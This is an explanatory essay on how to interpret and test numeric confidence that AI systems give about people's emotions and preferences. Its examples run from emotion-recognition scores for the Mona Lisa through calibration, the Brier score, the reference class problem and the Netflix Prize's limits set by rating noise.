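# Should AI systems state numeric confidence about other people's inner states?

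## What a number about someone's mind says

Many AI systems put numbers on people's inner states: what they feel, want, believe or intend, or lasting traits such as extraversion. In an early example that reached the newspapers, the computer scientist Nicu Sebe and his colleagues at the University of Amsterdam ran emotion-recognition software on a reproduction of the *Mona Lisa* in December 2005. The output was 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. Ten years later, the output of a Microsoft demonstration tool was only 43% happy, as Dunne (2015) reported in *Microsoft's New Emotion-Detecting App Deems the Mona Lisa 43% Happy*.

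According to Fox News' *Computer: Mona Lisa Was Mostly Happy*, the Amsterdam researchers meant the exercise as a bit of fun and knew the result would be unscientific. The software works on modern digital images and needs a neutral picture of the same person for comparison. Leonardo left no such picture, so Sebe used a composite of the faces of 10 women of Mediterranean ancestry. Jim Wayman, a biometrics researcher at San Jose State University, called the exercise "hocus pocus, not serious science", and added that it didn't hurt anybody.

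That is harder to say when the face belongs to a job applicant or a patient. People who want systems to state such numbers argue that anyone can check a number against what people report and correct it if it is wrong. People who object argue that a percentage makes what may be a guess about someone's mind look like a measurement. The two sides cannot make much progress until they know what the number means, and "83% happy" can mean at least four things.

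### Four readings of "83% happy"

The number could measure intensity, which would mean she was very happy, though not as happy as a person can be. *What if your laptop knew how you felt?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, described her as "happy (83 percent) and slightly disgusted (9 percent)", where "slightly" implies that the 9% means weak disgust. Moore (2015) also read the Microsoft scores as intensities, under the headline *Microsoft's new tool can tell you how happy, disgusted you are*.

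The number could also be a share of a mixture. *The sulk behind the smile of the 'Mona Lisa'* (Connor, 2005), published in the Independent, described the painting's subject as a blend of many emotions and quoted Sebe: "No one really shows one single facial expression." A share doesn't measure strength, so a faint smile and a broad grin could both be 83% happiness. Sebe seems to have preferred this reading, at least with journalists. He told the Christian Science Monitor that it was accurate science to say she displayed a mixture of emotions, but not to call her happy.

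His group's technical papers suggest that the number is a probability. *Machine Learning Techniques for Face Analysis*, by Valenti, Sebe and colleagues, shows their system analysing a person's face, with bars for "the relative probability of Happy compared to the other expressions". *Authentic facial expression analysis* (Sebe, Lew and colleagues, 2006) describes how a program calculates such probabilities. The program measures movements of the mouth, brows and cheeks, computes how probable each emotion label is given those measurements, and picks the most probable label. On this reading, 83% is the chance that "happy" is the right answer, which leaves a 17% chance that something else is. The number again doesn't measure the strength of the emotion, since a system could give a 99% probability that someone is mildly pleased.

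The last candidate is a classifier's raw score, the number a program computes before anyone has related it to anything in the world. *Secret of Mona Lisa's smile examined* (2005), an AFP report published in Dawn, says the software "makes a score with respect to six basic emotions". A raw score supports little more than a ranking. Harro Stokman, Sebe's colleague, drew only a ranking from it when he told reporters that a reading of 83% made happiness clearly the Mona Lisa's main emotion.

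Raw scores are easy to mistake for probabilities because developers usually rescale them. eWeek's *Microsoft Machine Learning Advances to Sensing Emotions* quotes Microsoft's advice to developers to take the emotion with the highest score. Microsoft had scaled the scores to sum to one. The simplest way to do that is to divide each score by the total, so scores of 10, 6 and 4 become 50%, 30% and 20%. This calculation doesn't take into account how often people with a 50% score for happiness turn out to be happy.

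Whether the two *Mona Lisa* results conflict depends on how we read them. As probabilities they do, since 83% makes happiness likely and 43% makes it slightly less likely than not. If they instead describe mixtures of expressions, they may differ mainly in how neutral they rate her face. The Amsterdam software rated her less than 1% neutral, whereas Mental Floss summarised the Microsoft result as half happiness and half neutral. Sebe compared her with a neutral face he had built himself, and a different one might have changed his figure considerably.

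The same stories also include another kind of percentage, which measures how many observers gave the same judgement. *Mona Lisa's smile decoded* (Le Roux, 2017) describes an experiment at the University of Freiburg in which close to 100% of people described her expression as happy. Each of their judgements is an observer label, meaning a judgement of someone's inner state by another person or a machine. Observers can all give the same label and still be wrong about what she felt.

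Microsoft built its tool on observer labels too. *Emotion Recognition for MS Cognitive Services* explains that more than 10 crowd workers labelled each training image so that the system could learn the spread of their answers. This was a sensible engineering choice. *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (2016) found that networks classified faces more accurately when they learned from the whole spread than from the majority label alone. But such a network learns to predict how a crowd would label a face, so its 43% is probably best understood as a prediction about labellers.

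### Why the probability reading is the one to test

From here on, a number such as 83% means the probability that a stated claim about a person is true. This reading is practical because a probability implies a frequency, which can be counted. Researchers can take all the faces that a system rated about 83% likely to be happy, ask the people what they felt, and check whether about 83 in every 100 say they were happy. Such self-reports are the usual standard for checking this kind of prediction.

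For the 2006 paper, Sebe and colleagues showed film trailers at a video kiosk, filmed viewers with a hidden camera, and interviewed them afterwards about their emotions. More than 60 people used the kiosk, and 28 students agreed to join the database. The researchers noted that some of them "appeared to be sad when they were actually happy". A system trained only on onlookers' labels could not detect this mismatch.

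The other readings can't be checked with the same count. People can rate the intensity of their own happiness from 0 to 100, but one person's 83 may be another's 60. If the software's rating differs from the person's, it is unclear whether the software is wrong or the two ratings use different scales. Mixtures are even harder to check, because few people have ever had to report their feelings as shares that add up to 100, and the shares shift whenever a designer adds a category to the list. With a raw score, a researcher can check whether people with higher scores are more often happy, then tally past cases to find how often each score went with happiness. That tally gives a probability, which can be tested in the ordinary way.

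The *Mona Lisa* figure still cannot be verified, because she cannot report what she felt. Even if she could, a single answer would not show whether 83% was a better estimate than 60%. At most, we could test how well the software's figures match the answers of many people who can report their feelings. Deciding what to ask them is a separate problem, since Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) describes a century of argument over how to classify emotions.

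### Who produces such numbers now

The most familiar numbers about people's minds are probably recommendation scores. When Netflix dropped its star ratings, it put a "% Match" beside each title and called it a prediction of what the viewer may enjoy. The company's help page, *How to rate TV shows and movies*, explains the percentage as "how close we think the match is", which sounds more like a degree of fit than a chance. The Independent's *Netflix could drop one of its most obvious features* described it as how likely a person is to enjoy the title, and reported that viewers found the score "confounding". They had some reason to be confused. If a 92% match is a probability, about eight in every hundred such recommendations should disappoint, but if it is a degree of fit, no particular number of disappointments would show that it was wrong.

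Emotion-recognition services sell scores to other businesses. Hume AI, which measures expression in voices and faces, gives the example of a caller who has been on hold for twenty minutes and receives a frustration score of 0.68. The company suggests using such scores in job interviews and sales coaching. Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API FAQ*, which covers an older version of the service that closed in June 2026, gives three of the four readings within a few paragraphs. It says that higher values mean more intense movements of the face or voice, that an expression contains a blend of emotions, and that the score reflects how likely an average observer would be to use that emotion word. For the current version, Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API* gives only one reading: "Every score is a probability from 0 to 1".

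Hume warned users of the older service that its outputs were not a direct readout of anyone's experience. Amazon's service returns an emotion with a confidence from 0 to 100. In *Emotion*, a reference page for developers, Amazon says that this is "not a determination of the person's internal emotional state" and that developers should not use it as one. Someone who sees "SAD, 96" on a screen without having read that page will very likely take it as such a determination.

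Language models have added new sources of numeric estimates about people's minds. A chatbot user can paste in a partner's messages and ask how likely it is that the partner is angry, and the model will often give a percentage. Researchers and companies also build digital twins, which are language models given data about a real person to answer questions as that person would. In medicine, clinical predictors use records, questionnaires or speech to estimate how likely it is that a patient is depressed or thinking of suicide. The arithmetic for checking the number is the same for a film recommendation and a psychiatric assessment, although the stakes differ enormously.

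### Calibrated, and still ignorant of the person

Suppose a system makes ten claims of the form "this viewer enjoyed the film", gives each a probability of 80%, and eight prove true. The system is calibrated on these ten claims because its stated probability matches the share that were true. Calibration is a property of a set of claims, so one viewer who hated the film does not show that the 80% was wrong; it allowed for two such viewers in ten. Ten claims are also too few to be strong evidence that the system is calibrated in general. A system whose 80% claims are true only 60% of the time would still get eight or more out of ten right about one time in six.

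To grade the probabilities themselves, forecasters commonly use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of claims, $p_i$ is the probability given to claim $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. In the example, each of the eight true claims has a gap of 0.2, which squares to 0.04, and each of the two false ones has a gap of 0.8, which squares to 0.64. The average is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. If the system had given all ten claims 99%, the same outcomes would have produced a score of about 0.20, because squaring penalizes confident misses heavily. Answering 50% to every claim always scores 0.25.

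Now suppose the system had no data on any of the ten viewers. Its designer knew only that 80% of the audience enjoys this film, and had it print 80% beside every name. That 80% is the base rate, the share of a group for whom a claim is true. The system would be as well calibrated as before, with the same Brier score of 0.16, but its output would not distinguish one viewer from another. Similarly, if 83% of people in a crowd are happy, an emotion service could give every face an 83% chance of being happy and be calibrated without processing any images.

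Such a system lacks resolution, the degree to which its probabilities separate people whose true answers differ. Suppose a second system assesses a hundred viewers, 80 of whom enjoyed the film. It gives a 95% chance of enjoyment to each viewer in a group of 80, of whom 76 enjoyed it, and 20% to each of the other 20, of whom 4 did. Both figures match the frequencies, so this system is also calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.07. The improvement from 0.16 comes entirely from telling viewers apart, which statisticians can show directly by splitting the Brier score into parts.

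The 80%-for-everyone system is therefore useful as a baseline that another system has to beat before anyone should believe it has learned something about the individual. A Brier score means little without one. If 95% of viewers enjoy a film, printing 95% beside every name scores about 0.05, so a personalised system that scores 0.16 is worse than the baseline. If only half enjoy it, printing 50% beside every name scores 0.25, and 0.16 is a substantial improvement.

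Netflix said its match score was based on the viewer's own habits and was "not a measure of overall popularity across the service". Good calibration could not confirm that, because a popularity score can also be perfectly calibrated. Netflix would have to show that its personal percentages are better at predicting what people enjoy than a single percentage per film for all viewers.

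## Decide what would make the number right or wrong

Netflix would have to decide what counts as enjoying a film before it could make that comparison. A viewer might watch to the end, press the thumbs-up button, and later tell a friend that the film was a waste of an evening. A prediction that she would enjoy it is right by the first two observations and wrong by the last. So the first step in judging a number about someone's inner state is to name the observation that would settle the claim. It is best to do this before seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to pick whichever observation makes the system look good.

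Sometimes it is easy to decide what counts as a right answer. In 2020 a Canon subsidiary set the doors of its Beijing office to open when someone smiled, Northeastern Global News reported. The system only had to detect a smile, and anyone nearby could see whether it was right. If the company had wanted to know who was happy to be at work, the same system could have misjudged most of the staff even if it detected every smile correctly.

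The choice of measure can also change what researchers conclude. Ryan Sangbaek Kim analysed 351,734 narratives and reported in *Robust to Which Measure?* (2026), a post for Research Communities by Springer Nature, that findings about emotion did not entirely hold when the measure changed.

### Four possible standards

A momentary self-report is a person's answer to a question about how they feel right now. Northeastern University's *Can AI help predict how you might be feeling next week?* (2026) describes a pilot study in which 34 people with a diagnosed emotional disorder rated how content, cheerful, sad and anxious they were on a seven-point scale. They did this five times a day for two weeks, giving up to 70 sets of ratings each. Such answers record a feeling before memory can change it. They miss whatever the person won't admit or hasn't noticed, and whatever the questionnaire leaves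 out, such as jealousy in this study.

A later self-report gives the person time to think. She may realise on Wednesday that what felt like tiredness on Tuesday was anger. But memory is selective. Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman found in 1996 that patients' later ratings of a painful medical procedure depended mostly on the worst moment and the last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long the procedure lasted.

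Agreement among observers is easy to collect, and it is available for people who cannot report their feelings, such as infants. It is also the right standard if the question is how someone comes across, as in interview coaching. But observers can agree about what a person feels and still be wrong. Barrett (2022), in *Context Reconsidered*, illustrates this with a close-up of Serena Williams, who seems to be screaming in terror but has just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open.

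The amount of agreement also depends on how researchers ask. Barrett cites a large review of emotion-recognition research in which 95% of the studies had people choose from a short list. Western participants picked the expected answer about 85% of the time, and participants from cultures less similar to the United States about 72%. When people can answer more freely, their answers vary widely, and they see sadness, concentration, hunger or a wish to be left alone in the same scowl.

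Checking a prediction against later behaviour doesn't rely on anyone's honesty or self-knowledge, and the behaviour is often what the user cares about. This works best for wants and intentions. If a system predicts that a customer intends to cancel a subscription, the company can wait to see whether they do. Behaviour is a poor guide to feelings, because any action has many possible causes. A partner who cancels dinner may be perfectly content but on a late train, and one who is furious may say nothing for the sake of the children.

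The choice of standard should depend on the intended use. A man wondering whether to apologise tonight needs to know what his partner feels now, while a couples' therapist may care more about how she will remember the evening. For claims about feelings, self-report is usually the best of the four standards, since the person has some access to the feeling that observers lack. But the number is then, strictly speaking, the probability that the person will report the feeling.

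### Three claims about one text message

Suppose a man cancels dinner at six on a Tuesday and his partner texts back "Fine." He pastes the exchange into a chatbot, which tells him it is 70% likely that she is angry with him. Nobody can score that estimate because it doesn't specify when she is angry, how much irritation counts as anger, or who decides. The table shows three ways to fill these gaps, along with a set of invented answers.

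| Time | Question and answer scale | Counts as angry | Answer | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 6.15 pm | To her: "How angry are you with him right now?" from 0 (not at all) to 6 (extremely) | 3 or more | 2 | False |
| Wednesday, 8 pm | To her: "Were you angry with him when he cancelled?" yes or no | Yes | Yes | True |
| Tuesday, 6.15 pm | To five friends who have read the messages: "Is she angry, hurt, tired or none of these?" | At least three say "angry" | Two say "angry", three say "hurt" | False |

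These answers don't contradict each other. On Tuesday she was tired and mildly annoyed. By Wednesday she had remembered that this was the third cancelled dinner in a month, and "angry" seemed the right word for how she had felt. The same 70% adds 0.09 to the system's Brier total if we score it against her Wednesday answer and 0.49 against her Tuesday one.

The cut-off matters as much as the timing. If 2 or more had counted as angry, the first claim would have been true without any change in her. The three claims are also unlikely to be equally probable. People probably find it easier to say "yes, I was angry" the next day than to give a 3 or higher on the spot, so a careful system would give the Wednesday claim a higher figure.

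In ordinary use, nobody phones her at 6.15 with a questionnaire, so developers have to build their record from volunteers who agree to answer such questions, and then argue that other people resemble the volunteers.

### Whether anger has a typical face

Friends' votes, or the output of a camera, would be a much better substitute for her answer if each emotion had its own recognisable expression. The psychologist Paul Ekman did most to develop basic emotion theory, according to which anger, fear, happiness and a few other emotions are evolved states, each with a typical expression that people everywhere produce and recognise, though culture and circumstances modify it. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University and a founder of the rival constructionist school, argues that the brain constructs each emotion in the moment from context and past experience. On her account,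 "anger" names a varied collection of episodes that need not share any expression, and a scowl has no emotional meaning by itself.

*Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett and colleagues, 2019) concludes that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that expressions differ between cultures, situations and individuals. The review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Waisman Center (2019), which quoted Barrett's estimate that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. The Association for Psychological Science has quoted her as saying less than 30%.

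The latest figure for Western studies is 35%. It comes from a 2026 paper by Barrett and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, which a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), summarises. In the other 65% of cases, people do other things, such as showing quiet solidarity or banging a fist on the table.

We can't tell from that figure alone how likely a scowling person is to be angry, because people also scowl for other reasons. Northeastern Global News' *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI* describes a study of photographs in which professional actors portrayed detailed scenarios. The actors scowled, frowned or laughed to show anger, and sometimes scowled to show concentration.

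Suppose a camera records 1,000 moments. People are angry in 100 of them and scowl in 35 of those 100. If they also scowl in 5% of the other 900 moments, that adds 45 scowls without anger, so a scowling person has a 44% chance of being angry (35 out of 80). If they scowl in 15% of the other moments, the chance falls to 21% (35 out of 170). In both cases a scowl is evidence of anger, because it raises the probability well above the 10% base rate. But nobody can turn a scowl into a probability without knowing how often people in that setting scowl for other reasons, and that rate will differ between an office and a football crowd.

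Scientists had hoped that machine learning would settle the dispute. For the 2026 paper, Barrett and colleagues examined machine-learning studies from both camps and found that the models had reproduced the researchers' own assumptions and examples, so the dispute remained unresolved. For example, if researchers label every training clip with one of six emotion words, the model will sort new clips into the same six groups, however varied the clips are. High accuracy may then mean only that the model has learned the labelling scheme.

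*Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (Westlin, Singh and colleagues, 2025) showed how much starting assumptions can matter. An earlier study had reported links between patterns of brain activity and 34 emotion categories, which it defined by ratings averaged over a group. Westlin and colleagues reanalysed the data with minimal assumptions about its structure and found large differences between individuals instead of the original links. *Down the Rashomon Hole* (Varma, 2026) describes a 2026 neuroscience symposium where four researchers with advanced machine-learning tools gave different answers when asked whether we can locate emotions in the brain.

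Barrett is a party to this dispute and co-wrote the reanalysis. But her criticism of the models also applies to her own side's work, and other researchers can test it. *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts* describes a contest in which 12 research groups received the same recordings of 30 volunteers, who had reported their feelings from moment to moment while watching frightening, boring, relaxing or amusing videos. The organisers varied the training and testing procedures to see whether differences in setup alone lead researchers to different theoretical conclusions.

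Defenders of basic emotion theory have a good answer to the figure on scowling. They never expected every angry person to scowl. Ekman wrote that each emotion has a family of related expressions, and people hide or exaggerate their expressions depending on who they are with. A search for six stereotyped faces will therefore miss much of any real pattern. A fairer test would look for many kinds of expression in everyday life.

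Alan Cowen, who later founded Hume AI, ran such a test with colleagues. According to Lindquist (2022), they used machine learning to classify facial expressions in 6 million YouTube videos of events such as weddings and sports, from 144 countries. They reported that 16 kinds of expression tended to occur in similar contexts around the world. But the videos show the situations in which people made each expression, not what they felt, and the network had learned its categories from human labels. The study is therefore better evidence that expressions are linked to situations in similar ways across cultures than that a camera can tell which emotion a particular person feels.

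Some writers have tried to reconcile the theories. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger compared them using the biologist Niko Tinbergen's four questions about behaviour: how it works, how it develops, what it is for and how it evolved. They concluded that basic emotion theories concentrate on evolution. A forum post, *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, proposes that Barrett and Ekman are each right to criticise an extreme position. It places innate behaviours in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and learned emotion concepts in the cortex. Barrett and colleagues reject any merger, arguing in *The theory of constructed emotion* that the two theories rest on incompatible assumptions and need different methods of evaluation.

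A developer can score the chatbot's forecast without settling the dispute between basic emotion theory and constructionism, because "She will answer 3 or more at 6.15" is true or false under either theory. The dispute matters if the developer wants to replace her answer with a reading of her face. If basic emotion theory is right, the reading is a noisy measure of something real, and better cameras and more data should improve it. If constructionism is right, the developer will need to check the readings against self-reports again for each new setting and population.

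### Preferences that form when someone asks

Self-reports have a related difficulty, because people may form a preference only when someone asks about it. In a 1973 study, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered pairs of bets to gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In one pair, bet A gave an 11-in-12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1-in-12 chance of losing 24. Bet B gave a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10-in-12 chance of losing 5. Each bet is worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But when the researchers asked for a selling price, 87% of those who had chosen A put a higher price on B.

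Asking people to choose between two bets and asking them to price each bet can give different answers about which one they prefer. Each answer is clear, and there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them the true one. Slovic and others concluded that people partly construct their preferences as they answer, using whatever the question brings to mind. Choosing draws attention to the odds of winning, and pricing draws attention to the size of the prize.

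Itamar Simonson, a marketing professor at Stanford, disputed in 2008 that this is the usual case, arguing that people also have inherent preferences, which they can discover when they try something new. Someone who loves mango at first taste doesn't seem to have built that liking from the wording of a question. Construction probably matters most when the options are unfamiliar or nearly equal in value, as in many of the choices that recommendation systems try to predict.

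Suppose a service gives an 80% chance that a woman prefers A to B, but she has never compared them. She may have no existing preference, but the figure can still be a sound forecast of her answer to a particular question. For example, 80% of similar people might choose A over B, while only 30% would put a higher price on A than on B. Both figures can be well calibrated, so "prefers A" has no single probability until someone specifies the question.

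The service can also change her answer by showing her the figure first. In 2003 Dan Cosley and colleagues showed users of a film-rating site predicted ratings that were sometimes deliberately too high or too low, and the users' own ratings moved towards the predictions. Showing her a 92% match may therefore make her more likely to give the answer it predicts. To test its predictions fairly, the service needs answers from people who have not seen them.

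### One person, many base rates

Once a claim has a standard, we still have to estimate its probability, and the natural starting point is a base rate. But the woman who texted "Fine." belongs to many groups, and their base rates can differ. Suppose that 30% of people who send their partner a one-word reply later say they were angry, as do 55% of people whose partner has just cancelled dinner. Suppose also that she was angry four of the last five times she wrote "Fine." All three figures can be correct, yet they give her a 30%, 55% or 80% chance of being angry. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

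The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group with reliable statistics, but narrow groups are small. Someone who is angry behind only half of her "Fine." messages would still be angry behind at least four out of five about 19% of the time, so a record of four out of five is weak evidence that her true rate is 80%. Groups can also overlap without either containing the other, and there may be no data on people who belong to both. The narrowest possible group contains only her, on that Tuesday, and its base rate is either 0% or 100%.

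The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that giving up the idea that probabilities are frequencies doesn't solve the problem. The other main interpretations of probability either face their own version of it or avoid it by saying too little about why probabilities should guide our actions. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. There is then one probability that she is angry given that she sent a one-word reply, and another given that she did so after a cancelled dinner, but no single probability apart from such conditions. This removes the puzzle about which figure is the real one, but Hájek concedes that it leaves open which one the man should act on.

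In 1985 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that if two computer programs forecast a very long series of events from the same information, and both are well enough calibrated, their probabilities must eventually agree. Both must be calibrated overall and on every subset of events that a computable rule could pick out in advance, such as all messages sent on Fridays. So a given body of information and a long enough record fix a probability for each individual case. A program with more information, such as the sound of her voice, could settle on a different figure that is just as well calibrated. Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2017) surveys many ways of defining one person's risk and still finds the concept elusive.

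A system can say what its figure depends on: "Of people who sent a reply like this after a cancelled dinner, about 55% later said they were angry." The man can then add what he knows, such as that she writes "Fine." to everyone. If the system says only "55% likely that she is angry," he can't tell whether it has already taken that into account.

### Claims that nobody can settle

One simple rule is to give a claim a number only if some observation could settle it. The argument for this rule is that percentages seem authoritative because people associate them with counting. If no observation could ever be evidence for or against "83% happy", there would be no reason to choose 83% over 38%.

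Subjective Bayesians, who treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, reject the rule. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed this view in the 1920s and 1930s, measured a belief by the odds at which someone would bet on it. A historian can be 70% sure that a king died of poison, although no one will ever test the body. Beliefs that are never tested can still guide decisions. The man has to decide tonight whether to apologise, and his decision depends on how likely he thinks it is that she is angry. If the chatbot declines to give a number, he will act on a vaguer estimate of his own.

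I think this refutes the rule as stated, but it does little to justify the chatbot's number. Subjective Bayesians mainly require beliefs to be coherent, which only rules out sets of probabilities that would guarantee a loss to a clever bookmaker, so a system could coherently give 70% or 5% for "angry". De Finetti's bets also need terms specifying when each side pays, and nobody can write those terms for "angry" until someone has defined what counts as anger.

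Bayesian forecasters still need to check their forecasts when the answers become known. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. If only 40% of the claims given 70% confidence prove true, that is as much a problem for a Bayesian as for any other forecaster.

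A more reasonable rule is to judge the number by the system's record on similar claims. If a patient can no longer communicate, a hospital cannot ask her whether she is in distress, but it can test the system on patients who can answer. Good results would justify some confidence in the number for her, provided the two groups show distress in similar ways, which the hospital would have to argue for separately. The *Mona Lisa* figure has much weaker support, because a record with living people in front of a camera is little evidence about a painted face.

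Some claims cannot be supported even in this way. Suppose the chatbot adds that she may be hiding her anger from herself. A denial would then prove nothing, and a pleasant evening would only show how well she hides it. The man could question her, her friends and everyone like her without learning whether 70% was a better figure than 7%, so the chatbot should not give him a number.

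## Measure how steady people's own answers are

Whether a viewer liked a film is one of the easier claims to check, because she can rate it from one to five stars after watching it. Recommender systems have predicted such ratings since the early 1990s, and researchers have checked millions of these predictions, so there is an unusually long record of predicting people's preferences numerically. That record shows that a viewer may give the same film a different number of stars if she is asked again a month later. Her rating also tends to shift towards the site's prediction if she sees it before rating. A developer who overlooks her inconsistency will blame the system for errors that no system could avoid, and may also overestimate the system's accuracy by ignoring the prediction's influence on her rating.

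### Asking the same people twice

*Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) reports an early test of how consistently people rate films. The researchers ran a film recommendation service by email at Bellcore, an American telephone research company, and its members rated films from 1 to 10. Six weeks after 100 early members had sent in their ratings, the researchers asked them to rate the same films again. Twenty-two replied, but three had evidently copied their first answers. For the other 19, the correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.83, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two sets rose and fell exactly together.

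Hill and colleagues used this figure to work out how accurately any program could predict ratings. If each rating is the person's true liking plus a random error, two ratings from the same person both contain error, but a perfect estimate of the true liking contains none. Under standard statistical theory, the highest possible correlation between predictions and ratings is then the square root of 0.83, or about 0.91. Researchers who predict survey answers use a similar limit, called the retest ceiling. The best Bellcore method reached 0.62, and the ratings of two nationally known film critics reached 0.22. Most of the gap between 0.62 and a perfect correlation came from the method's own errors rather than from inconsistency in viewers' ratings.

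Nineteen volunteers are too few to establish the ceiling at 0.91, and people who answer a second long questionnaire may be unusually careful raters. In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) had 118 people rate 100 films three times, with at least a day between the first two occasions and at least 15 days between the second and third. The typical gap between a person's two ratings of the same film ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 stars on a five-star scale, depending on which ratings the researchers compared. People were more consistent about films they loved or hated than about films they had mild opinions of.

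In a third experiment, described in *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017), 67 people rated the same trailers five times, with other trailers mixed in to make their earlier ratings harder to remember. About 35% always gave the same rating, half used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more. Half the participants changed their rating at least once for the trailer with the steadiest ratings, and nine in ten did for the trailer with the least steady.

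The length of the gap between ratings matters in such studies. After a day, some people repeat the rating they remember, which makes them look steadier than they are. After six weeks, some have changed their minds about the film, and researchers can't tell a real change of taste from a careless answer. No gap works for a passing feeling. A researcher can't ask the woman who texted "Fine." how angry she is at 6.15 and then repeat the question under the same conditions, because her anger may have changed by 6.30. At best, the researcher can ask the question in two ways within the same minute, such as "How angry are you with him?" and "How annoyed are you with him?", and treat the difference between her answers as a rough guide to the noise.

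### The magic barrier

*Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2004) pointed out that many new algorithms for predicting film ratings had an average error of about 0.73 stars, and that old and new algorithms performed about equally well once each was properly tuned. It suggested that the field might be approaching a "magic barrier" set by the natural variability of people's ratings.

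The barrier follows from a short piece of algebra. Call the viewer's rating $r$, her true liking $t$ and the noise $e$, so that $r = t + e$. The noise averages zero and has a standard deviation (its typical size) of $\sigma$. A system makes a prediction $p$. If nothing the system knows helps it to foresee the noise, then on average

$$(r - p)^2 = (t - p)^2 + \sigma^2$$

The first term on the right is the system's mistake about her liking, and the second is her inconsistency. A perfect system would reduce the first term to zero but could not change the second. Recommender researchers usually report the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. That figure cannot fall below $\sigma$, except by luck in a small sample.

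Suppose the noise in people's ratings is 0.6 stars and the system's estimates of true liking are also typically off by 0.6. Its measured error is the square root of 0.36 + 0.36, or about 0.85. If engineers made the estimates perfect, the measured error would fall only to 0.6. Someone who didn't know about the noise would think the system still had most of its original error.

*Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* did this on a commercial film site by collecting repeated ratings from its users. The gap between two ratings includes the noise from both, so its typical size is $\sqrt{2}$ times $\sigma$. The gaps of 0.56 to 0.82 stars that Amatriain and colleagues measured therefore imply noise of about 0.39 to 0.58 stars, and these lower figures limit how accurate a predictor can be.

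The barrier also depends on what information the system has. Some apparent noise has causes, such as a bad day or a much better film the night before. Yehuda Koren, a member of the team that won the Netflix Prize, found that a person's ratings are higher on some days than others, and he reduced his prediction errors by estimating an adjustment for each day. Once a system can predict part of the noise, that part no longer counts towards $\sigma$. A measured barrier is therefore a limit for systems without information about the viewer's day, and a better-informed system might get below it.

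### What the Netflix Prize says about one viewer

In October 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could reduce the error of its recommendation program, Cinematch, by 10%. It released about 100 million ratings by 480,000 subscribers and kept back another 2.8 million for scoring. Almost three years later, a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won with an error of 0.8567 stars. A rival team matched that error to four decimal places but submitted its entry 20 minutes later.

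Few viewers would know what to make of an error of 0.8567 stars. The share of predictions that miss by more than one star is easier to interpret, and it can be calculated from the typical error if the errors roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. The last row of the table uses the barrier that Jasberg and Sizov estimated for the Netflix data.

| Predictor | Typical error in stars | Misses by more than one star |
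|---|---|---|
| The film's average rating, for everyone | 1.054 | 34% |
| Cinematch in 2006 | 0.9525 | 29% |
| The winning entry in 2009 | 0.8567 | 24% |
| A perfect predictor, by Jasberg and Sizov's estimate | 0.6687 | 13% |

If the errors were normally distributed, about a quarter of the winner's predictions would miss by more than a star, the difference between "liked it" and "really liked it" on Netflix's scale. Real errors are not exactly normal, because viewers can give only whole stars from one to five, but the estimate should be about right.

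The same assumption lets us convert a predicted rating into a probability. Suppose the winning program predicts 4.0 stars for a viewer, and we count four or five stars as liking the film. She will give at least four stars if her opinion lands above 3.5, which has a probability of about 72%. Knowing that her true liking was exactly 4.0 would raise this only to about 77%, because her own inconsistency would still sometimes produce three stars. To justify a 92% chance that she will like a film, the program would have to predict about 4.7 stars. Few films would earn that from most viewers, so if a site prints 92% beside a long list of titles, the number either means something else or is overstated.

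The prize results also help compare personal predictions with a single figure per film, which is the comparison the "% Match" score needed. Predicting each film's average rating gives a squared error of 1.11, the winning program's predictions give 0.73, and the estimated barrier is 0.45. Knowing the individual's ratings therefore removed a little over half of the error that a perfect predictor could have removed. With the lower noise figures from Amatriain and colleagues, the share is between 40% and 50%.

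The barrier of 0.67 is a rough estimate. Jasberg and Sizov had no repeated ratings from Netflix subscribers, so they assumed that subscribers rating whole films were as inconsistent as their own 67 participants rating trailers. They calculated a barrier of 0.73 for their own experiment, but used only the 213 of 335 cases in which a participant's rating of a trailer had changed. If they had included the unchanged ratings as having no noise, the figure would have been about 0.58. Their conclusion that the winner had not reached the barrier still holds after this correction, since a lower barrier leaves more room for improvement.

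Jasberg and Sizov also showed why the last decimal places of a score mean little. If all the subscribers rated their films again, the noise in their ratings would differ, and every program's score would change. They estimated that this would shift the Netflix barrier by about 0.0007 stars, seven times the smallest difference Netflix used to rank the teams. As programs approach the barrier, it gets harder to tell which one is best, and a company may pay for an improvement that would disappear if it asked its customers again.

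### People rate what they chose to watch

Netflix scored the teams on ratings that subscribers had volunteered, and people mostly rate films they chose to watch because they expected to like them. The winning team's prediction error may therefore not apply to films a viewer would never have picked.

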